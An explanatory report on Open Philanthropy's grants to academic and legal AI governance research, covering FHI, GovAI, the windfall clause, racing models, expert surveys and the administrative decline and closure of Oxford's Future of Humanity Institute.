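# University centres and legal scholarship on AI governance funded by Open Philanthropy

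## The funder, its academic grants and the kinds of research home

AI governance is the study and design of the laws, institutions and norms that shape how companies and governments build and use advanced artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded academic work in this field, mostly since 2017. Its grantees include the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which operated at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI in 2018 and has been an independent nonprofit since 2021. For legal research, it has funded law professors in several countries and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent research organisation formerly called the Legal Priorities Project.

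These grantees work for very different employers, and people in the field disagree about which arrangement suits the research. Some of the legal scholars want courts to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk, while others want regulators to set binding rules before any harm occurs.

### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its people worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). They researched causes and chose grantees, and the foundation supplied the money.

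Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion by the time it was renamed (Coefficient Giving, 2025), most of it to causes unrelated to AI governance, such as malaria, farm animal welfare and housing. Donors other than Good Ventures provided just over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten months or so of 2025. Most of the academic AI grants were made before this growth, so the money for them came very largely from the couple behind Good Ventures.

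When the organisation changed its name, it also turned each programme into a fund that other donors can join. The AI programme is now a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures contribute to the fund. The word "Open" in the old name had also stopped fitting, because the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert in its early years but gave up the practice as it grew.

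### What the funder wants from AI governance

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2020, defines AI governance broadly to include norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, in private bodies as well as governments. Open Philanthropy is mainly concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and with the catastrophes it might cause.

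The same essay explains why so much of the money went to research. Open Philanthropy was often unsure whether a given policy would help or do damage. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. The essay calls this "sign uncertainty" and illustrates its effect with a $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, its expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If a third of that 60% is really a chance of harm, the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of damage. Its expected value then falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

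By that reasoning, a funder that cannot tell good policies from bad ones should first pay people to work out which are good, and should train more people to do so. Open Philanthropy did both. It also paid for advice to governments and companies, and for advocacy in the few areas where it had reached a view.

### How the funder makes a grant

A staff investigator usually approaches the grantee, though the organisation sometimes runs open calls. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages: a first expression of interest, an investigation, conditional approval by senior staff, formal approval by whichever body will pay, and a closing evaluation. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants are funded, so conditional approval is effectively the final decision.

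The company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants itself. It sends a recommendation to an affiliated entity or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and transfers the money. The funder therefore writes on its pages that it "recommended" a grant.

According to *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Coefficient Giving lets a programme officer make up to 10% of grants through a much shorter process, even if senior staff are not persuaded. For some FHI and GovAI grants, a committee set the amount instead. This was Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support, named after the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy set the amount of GovAI's 2020 grant by pooling the committee members' judgments.

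Universities get somewhat worse terms than other recipients. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* caps a university's overheads at 10% of direct costs and calls the cap non-negotiable, whereas other organisations can typically charge 15%. Universities also wait longer for payment after approval, with a median in 2024 of 50 days for American universities and 22 for other American nonprofits. Abroad, the medians were 76 and 40 days. These figures cover every cause the funder supports. An extra month could matter to a group trying to answer a government consultation, though it hardly matters to a three-year fellowship.

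A grantee may spend general support as it chooses. A restricted grant pays for a named project, and the grantee must return any unspent money or ask for an extension.

### Four kinds of research home

A university centre is a group of researchers employed by a university, which also holds the money, appoints staff through its own procedures and promotes people chiefly for academic publication. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was such a centre, within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and when Open Philanthropy supported its early-career programmes in 2021, the money went through the University of Oxford. A funder can still influence hiring. FHI announced its 2018 award as up to £13.3 million, with £6 million committed up front and the rest contingent on hiring. Oxford's newer AI Governance Initiative, at the Oxford Martin School, is also a university centre. Good Ventures' *University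 of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* describes a programme there for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

A programme run by one professor is smaller and more personal. The professor already has a post, picks the fellows or assistants and is expected to produce papers with them, while the university signs their contracts and receives the gift. UCLA's programme had two professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, who planned to hire two fellows for three years to do academic research, publish and hold workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. Funding can also move with a researcher between universities. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale two gifts for the political scientist Allan Dafoe, which covered two research assistants and his salary, relocation and health insurance for a year's work at FHI. After he moved, Open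 Philanthropy supported the same research through Oxford. At the small end of the range, Open Philanthropy gave Touro, a university in New York, less than $20,000 for the legal research of one professor, Gabriel Weil.

GovAI since 2021 and LawAI belong to a different type, the independent research institute with academic ties. Such institutes employ their own staff and hold their own money, and their directors and boards make hiring decisions without consulting a faculty. They also have no tenure committee, so they can reward advice to a regulator as readily as a journal article. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists legal research, consulting for governments, academia and industry, and fellowships and events, carried out by a core team that grew from 20 to 28 people during the year. The academic ties are through people employed by universities, such as Noam Kolt, a LawAI research affiliate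 and an assistant professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he leads the Governance of AI Lab (LawAI, *Noam Kolt*). Open Philanthropy has also paid to train newcomers to AI law outside universities. It supported the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works on field-building (fellowships, courses and events that draw people into a research area), and a summer fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project.

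A think tank also hires its own people and holds its own money. Its distinguishing feature is that it writes for officials and legislators, so a well-timed memo may do more for an analyst's standing than a law review article would. The funder's think tank grantees include the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the much older Carnegie Endowment. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, a copy of the funder's entry, covers the first, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* covers the second.

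In practice, the labels are used loosely. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, written for donors, calls LawAI an independent think tank, and the two kinds differ little in legal form. The employer also does not always hold the grant money. In 2020, while GovAI was still part of FHI, its grant went through an outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* records that FHI received money for administration in November 2021 through another charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Oxford, however, had handled FHI's grant for early-career researchers that same year.

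### The grants

Open Philanthropy published eight grants to FHI, worth about $20.4 million together. GovAI's published grants come to about $15.8 million. Ten of them stand on a list kept by Open Philanthropy, and an eleventh appears in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. Among other universities, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received a 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy for research on AI trends and their effects. The main published grants to universities, GovAI and legal organisations, in order of date, are these:

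| Grantee | Date | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale University | 2017 | $299,320 | Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Two fellows, research and meetings | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Oxford | 2018 | $429,770 | Dafoe's research, continued at FHI | Open Philanthropy |
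| FHI | July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and long-range strategy | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral places | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2020 | $450,000 | General support, for three visiting researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | 2021 | $3,121,861 | Early-career programmes, two years | Open Philanthropy |
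| FHI | November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration and operations | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Research and field-building, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Legal Priorities Project | 2023 | $75,000 | Summer fellowship in law and AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Touro | 2024 | $19,783 | Gabriel Weil's legal research | Open Philanthropy |
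| Vista Institute for AI Policy | 2024 | $846,265 | Operations and field-building in AI law | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | November 2024 | $600,000 and $400,000 | General support, two grants | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building | Open Philanthropy |
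| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | March 2025 | $5,423,018 | Technical AI governance programme, four years | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 2025 | $3,600,000 | Research on AI trends and impacts | Open Philanthropy |

Georgetown University received $55 million over five years to launch its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to the grant text that Granted AI reproduces. That is more than the published grants to FHI and GovAI combined.

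The four grants for law (UCLA, the Legal Priorities Project, Touro and Vista) total about $2.5 million, and UCLA received well over half. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project* describes a separate grant of $264,666 over two years to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government for policy work on protecting AI systems from theft. Think tanks can attract much larger sums. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 grant was $11,510,081 over two years, roughly four times as much per year as the Oxford Martin programme receives. Carnegie's April 2025 grant was much smaller, at $443,732 for one project.

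Another open call for AI governance proposals closed on 25 January 2026. Its subjects included legal frameworks for AI accountability and liability. Universities and nonprofits could apply, and the listing, *Request for Proposals*, gave a typical grant as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. In a later notice, which Granted AI copied, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had funded some of the applications and expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026. It also planned to spend less staff time on this call and more on finding gaps itself. Scholars whom its investigators have not noticed may therefore find it harder to get funding.

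### Limits of the grant record

Open Philanthropy does not publish all of its grants. Its page *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives safety, privacy and impact as reasons. On impact, it explains that a grantee working on a contentious political issue may not want to forewarn its opponents, which could easily apply to AI legislation. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside tally, is based on public grants, and its compiler did not know the total of the others. Since 2023 Open Philanthropy has also left most individuals' names off its grant pages, so a scholar funded directly rather than through a university would be hard to trace.

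Published grant amounts can change after the award. Open Philanthropy once listed GovAI's May 2023 grant at $1.5 million. Good Ventures lists it at $3 million, after an update in July 2024, so some of the money dated 2023 may have been added later. Open Philanthropy revised the total for FHI's 2018 award five times and gives the maximum as £13,428,434, slightly more than FHI announced. The lists are also incomplete; Good Ventures describes GovAI's June 2025 grant as following support in May 2025, but Open Philanthropy's list of GovAI grants ends in February.

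The amount awarded can also differ from the amount spent. Database entries list each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not the money spent or returned, and by default the funder asks for no formal written reports. For example, Open Philanthropy (2017) expected FHI to put £1 million of its £1.62 million in general support into reserves, which at the time was about a year's running costs.

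The share that went to AI governance is even harder to determine. FHI also worked on biosecurity and other risks. Open Philanthropy estimated that less than 35% of the 2018 award supported governance, or under $4.3 million of the $12.25 million now published, but called these fractions "just guesses". The funder gives less explanation for newer grants because it stopped writing a short summary page for most grants in mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*.

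## The case for a university home: AI governance research at Oxford, 2016 to 2021

Very few people worked on AI governance full-time in 2016. Allan Dafoe, whose group would become GovAI, wrote two years later that governments and companies wanted guidance while scholars gave the subject almost no attention. The best argument for a university home in that situation is that a university can employ people to study a question before anyone will pay for the answers, recruit graduate students from many disciplines, and give unknown researchers an affiliation that ministers recognise. How well Oxford's record supports this argument depends on how good the work was and how much of it needed to be done at Oxford.

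### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI names as its predecessors the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which began at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe, an assistant professor at Yale, joined FHI to set up the Oxford programme, which led to GovAI a year later. His team grew into FHI's largest, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

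Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates Open Philanthropy's gifts to Yale to July 2017, so Dafoe's group already existed when that money arrived. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, also funded him at Yale, and its *Governance of AI Programme* lists $276,000. Open Philanthropy's much larger 2018 award to FHI was partly for the programme. *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists keeping and attracting programme staff among the main uses of the money, along with biosecurity hires and a training scheme for young researchers.

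FHI was part of a philosophy faculty, an unusual place for a political scientist. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and that appointment panels included outside faculty members who wanted output they could recognise as academic. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, with desks in every available corner.

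### Why Open Philanthropy backed FHI in 2017

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the gift in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which are irregular and hard to predict, and it had only about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. A director in that position often has to make job offers conditional on a grant application, and cannot promise current staff that their jobs will outlast the grants that fund them. The gift would add £1 million to the reserves, so that FHI could make firm offers and keep staff employed between grants. The rest would pay for junior staff.

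Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people, was the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also liked the breadth of FHI's researchers and its technical collaboration with the AI company DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record. FHI's staff also shared the values of effective altruism, which counted in its favour. Beckstead knew the institute well, having co-written an FHI report with Bostrom and others in 2014.

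The reservations about FHI were fairly blunt. Junior researchers got little attention from a senior figure and might have chosen or carried out projects better with more guidance. Much of FHI's most important work was Bostrom's own, which was already funded, so additional money might achieve much less than earlier funding. FHI had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy, and its limited grasp of machine learning and biotechnology could hurt its credibility on both subjects.

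Universities are supposed to be good at supervising young researchers closely, so the first complaint counts against FHI more than against universities. Dafoe's arrival probably improved supervision and reduced the dependence on Bostrom, because it gave FHI a second research leader and a team with its own programme. It did less to fix the shortage of policy experience, since Dafoe was also an academic and his first large product was a list of research questions.

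### A research agenda for the field

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, distinguishes AI governance from AI safety, which deals with how engineers build AI systems. He illustrates his concern by imagining that, in a year's time, a leading laboratory realises that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research. The laboratory does not know which abilities will come first or how to make them safe. The governance problem is to have advice and institutions ready for the laboratory, and for the governments around it, before this happens.

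The agenda divides research into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by analogy with building a new city:

- **Technical landscape:** what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what making it safe would cost. In the city, this is the price and strength of steel.
- **AI politics:** what companies, governments and publics want, and how their rivalry could leave all of them worse off. The city has developers, residents and businesses with conflicting plans.
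- **Ideal governance:** which laws, norms and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate, much like a master plan for the city.

Dafoe's agenda gives four routes to catastrophe as reasons for urgency. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overturn. AI could upset the military balance and set off a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one. Superhuman systems could pursue goals that conflict with human values. Even without any of these, constant competition could force everyone to sacrifice what they care about to keep up. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and concludes that good institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. This is a strong claim that reflects a political scientist's view of the problem. An engineer who thinks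 the safety problem may have no practical solution would not accept that good institutions are close to sufficient.

The division changed over time. In an early talk at Stanford, which CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* advertised while he was still at Yale, Dafoe called the third cluster "AI governance". His slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019) added a fourth, policy, for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action. The original three offered little that officials could use to draft legislation.

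Dafoe wrote explicitly for readers who already prioritised extreme risks. He singled out Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, among others, for their input. The funder's staff therefore helped shape the questions that its grants then paid people to answer. A university post does not prevent this closeness, but it gives the scholar an employer and an audience other than the funder.

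### A model of racing developers

The agenda's warnings about a race between developers drew on a model by the FHI researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). *Racing to the Precipice* describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. When µ is high, capability affects the result much more than skipping precautions does. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

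When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, and since it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). This holds if µ is smaller than *en*; otherwise, teams choose complete safety.

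The other two cases need more algebra. With µ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Less obviously, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging projects and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret.

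The secrecy result concerns only what rivals know about each other's capability. It is easy to overextend, because the model has no regulator who might learn about a developer's safety tests. The model also has a single finish line and the same enmity between every pair of teams. It is useful mainly for showing that careful people can end up taking large risks even when nobody wants a disaster. FHI published it in October 2013, more than three years before receiving general support from Open Philanthropy.

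### Malicious use and China's strategy

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of two 2018 reports on threats that governments already recognised, came out of a workshop FHI held in 2017 on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. Miles Brundage was the first of its 26 authors, who came from FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and elsewhere. They sorted the dangers into digital security (such as automated phishing), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as surveillance and faked video). They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, enable new ones, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. The report was a forecast by informed people and contained no experiment. It was valuable largely because AI developers and security specialists jointly backed its warnings.

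Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* was closer to ordinary scholarship. Ding, a graduate student at Oxford who reads Chinese, compared China with the United States on chips, data, research and commercial activity. China led only on access to data. Ding combined the four measures into an index, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. The weights are a matter of judgment, and the figures are for 2018. Sandberg credits the study with correcting several common misconceptions about US–China competition, which mattered to researchers who worried about AI races.

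### The windfall clause

The group's most detailed proposal for a new institution was the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with the original idea. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked it out as a kind of income tax that a company imposes on itself. The rate depends on the company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy:

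| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in that band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2.412 trillion, which takes it to 1% of world output, it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

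A company might agree to this because such profits are so unlikely that the promise costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues give the company a 1% chance of reaching that level, assume it then pays the same sum every year for ever, and discount at 10% a year. They put the present cost at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. But discounting the same payments from 2060 back to 2019 gives about $1 billion. The argument still holds at that figure, though the promise looks less like ordinary corporate giving.

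The legal argument also depends on the low expected cost. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. The comparison is with the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year, but the options later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

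O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, and its money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. They admit that a determined company could evade its promise and that careful drafting would only partly prevent this. *Democratising AI* (2023) later presented the clause as a middle way, in case taxes proved inadequate for windfall profits. The clause can't be tested in practice until a signatory's profits exceed 0.1% of world output.

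A longer version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), lists its funders as Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI. OpenAI is one of the companies that such a clause would bind, and the lead author's contact address was there.

### Asking researchers and the public

FHI was already surveying experts about the future of AI before Dafoe arrived. Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. They defined this as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

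In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the survey that became the standard reference, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and the team found only small differences between respondents and a sample of those who had not replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

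Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could take over every occupation, and their pooled answer was 122 years. Either people think differently about jobs and tasks, or the respondents had no settled view. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on AI risks a higher priority than it had.

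Later surveys at first barely changed the date. Baobao Zhang and others asked again in late 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A survey run in 2022 also gave 2060, but the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the date at 2047. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The wording also affected the dates. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked to name a probability for a given year.

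These are records of opinion, and the opinions have lagged behind events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. In 2016, the median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast reflects the views of a few specialists and may also be wrong. Attitudes have shifted too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier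 development.

Zhang and Dafoe also surveyed the American public in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), for which YouGov polled 2,000 adults in June 2018. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management. The 82% is weaker support for regulation than it looks, because people can agree that a technology needs careful management without favouring a particular law. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. That is a much earlier date than the researchers gave, but for a lower standard. The public remains warier than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United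 States over 20 years, against 57.5% of experts.

### Which of this work needed a university

The clearest argument for basing AI governance research at a university is that universities train graduate students. In 2018 there were hardly any specialists in the field to hire, and a think tank, unlike a university, cannot award doctorates. Ding was a graduate student, as was Zhang, who worked on the 2016 survey from Yale's political science department. From 2018 FHI also funded doctoral places at Oxford, and Sandberg reports that the students came from nearly every academic division, in subjects including law, clinical medicine and zoology.

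Access to academic grants is another advantage of a university home. The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty and helped pay for the windfall report. Such grants made the group less dependent on one American foundation, but they also brought uneven income, which Open Philanthropy's reserves were meant to smooth out.

Journals mattered less than one might expect, because the people who needed the work had it before journals published it. The race model appeared in a journal in 2016 and the researcher survey in 2018, but Dafoe's agenda cited the first as a technical report and the second as a preprint. Peer review may have helped the work win over sceptical academics.

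These papers show little sign of help from other Oxford departments. The partners on the 2016 survey came from Yale and from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. Those on the malicious-use report came from Cambridge and from industry, and GovAI members wrote the windfall paper on their own. Oxford's name may have persuaded some of these people to take part. It may also have helped the researchers gain access to politicians. Dafoe spoke to a European Parliament subcommittee and several colleagues gave presentations to the British Parliament, but no one can say how many of these invitations an independent institute would have missed.

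The surveys and the windfall clause could have been produced outside a university. AI Impacts led the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel. Drafting the windfall clause took people who knew corporate law and had time to think, but they didn't have to work at a university.

In FHI's early years, though, few other employers would have paid for that time. The Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research at the university, supplied about 60% of FHI's money from 2005 to 2016, by Sandberg's figures. Oxford had kept a small group working on unfashionable questions for more than a decade before Open Philanthropy became its main funder. The university was less useful once money was plentiful and the group wanted to hire quickly. From 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring.

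## The case against a university home: the closing of the Future of Humanity Institute

The main argument against a university home is that a centre depends on its host to make appointments and approve spending, so a donor can give it more money without giving it more freedom to use it. A slow, overstretched or unsympathetic host can stop the work without objecting to the research, by not processing appointments and letting contracts run out. FHI's last years are the best evidence for this. The institute had generous funding and a subject that governments were beginning to take seriously, yet it shrank for more than three years and closed on 16 April 2024.

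### An award the faculty struggled to spend

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. Most of the money was for people. Until 2021 it covered the costs of the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at FHI, and it also supported up to eight graduate students. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that FHI outgrew the faculty that housed it and came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

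More than half of the maximum award depended on FHI recruiting staff, which made the faculty's hiring procedures unusually important. This condition protected Open Philanthropy from paying for empty posts, but it also meant that FHI would not receive that money if the faculty stopped hiring. When Open Philanthropy last revised its figures, in January 2021, it had committed dollars worth between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of the time. Roughly £4 million of the maximum therefore still depended on new hires about six months before the three-year award was due to end.

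Sandberg writes that a large part of the award remained unspent and blames the faculty's limited capacity to hire and the freezes that followed. He gives no figure. The unspent part may include money that Open Philanthropy had already committed as well as money it never released.

### The freeze

The faculty froze hiring and fundraising, starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it shocked FHI's staff, though some had seen it coming. In 2019, staff had listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document, and many named some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze.

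Neither freeze was complete. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions on hiring, and Open Philanthropy routed its 2021 grant of $3.1 million for early-career programmes through Oxford. The faculty may have made an exception for that grant or approved the application before the freeze took effect. The grant paid to train young researchers at around the time when, by Ough's account, FHI could no longer take on new research scholars.

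FHI's own employment policy sped up its decline. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual people. But once the faculty stopped new appointments, the short contracts meant that staff numbers fell every year without anyone deciding whether a particular person should leave. FHI also lost its largest team when GovAI left in 2021.

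By June 2022, FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, who ran much of its administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. Seven months earlier, Open Philanthropy had made a grant for FHI's administration through an outside charity. The grant evidently did not solve the problem, perhaps because FHI still needed the faculty's approval for appointments and spending.

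### What former staff say the rules cost

The best-known complaint is about a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Sandberg reports that getting the money into FHI's account within the faculty took 308 emails, and that an administrator jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford". At three minutes each, the emails would have taken about two working days. Waiting for replies probably did more harm than the work itself.

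A lost grant during the pandemic is a more serious example. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and produced analysis for officials in several governments. At one point it reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough writes that accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit intended to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Former staff believe people died as a result, but no one can establish that without knowing what governments would have done with better forecasts. The episode does show how a university can miss a short period in which research is useful, and researchers who advise on AI legislation face similar deadlines.

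Recruitment was difficult even before the freeze. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments of people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and that insisting on conventional academic careers effectively blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. FHI lost at least one new recruit because the faculty moved so slowly. It also had to follow Oxford's pay scales, even if its donors were willing to pay more. These restrictions are a particular handicap in AI governance, which needs lawyers, engineers and political scientists. FHI could sometimes get round them, as Dafoe's arrival in 2017 shows.

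Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough sent Oxford detailed questions and received only the statement it had already issued. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Oxford may have a good answer to some of these complaints, but it has not given one publicly. Ough's shorter version of the story, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, appeared in the magazine *Asterisk*, which discloses funding from Open Philanthropy.

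### An appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to FHI staff, the university reacted badly. Ough does not give Oxford's account of the conversation, but the reaction is easy to understand. A large donor was asking a university to loosen its control over a group that the donor funded, and universities have good reasons to resist such requests, since their independence depends partly on not letting donors decide how they are run. Open Philanthropy also had little leverage, because withholding money would have hurt mainly FHI.

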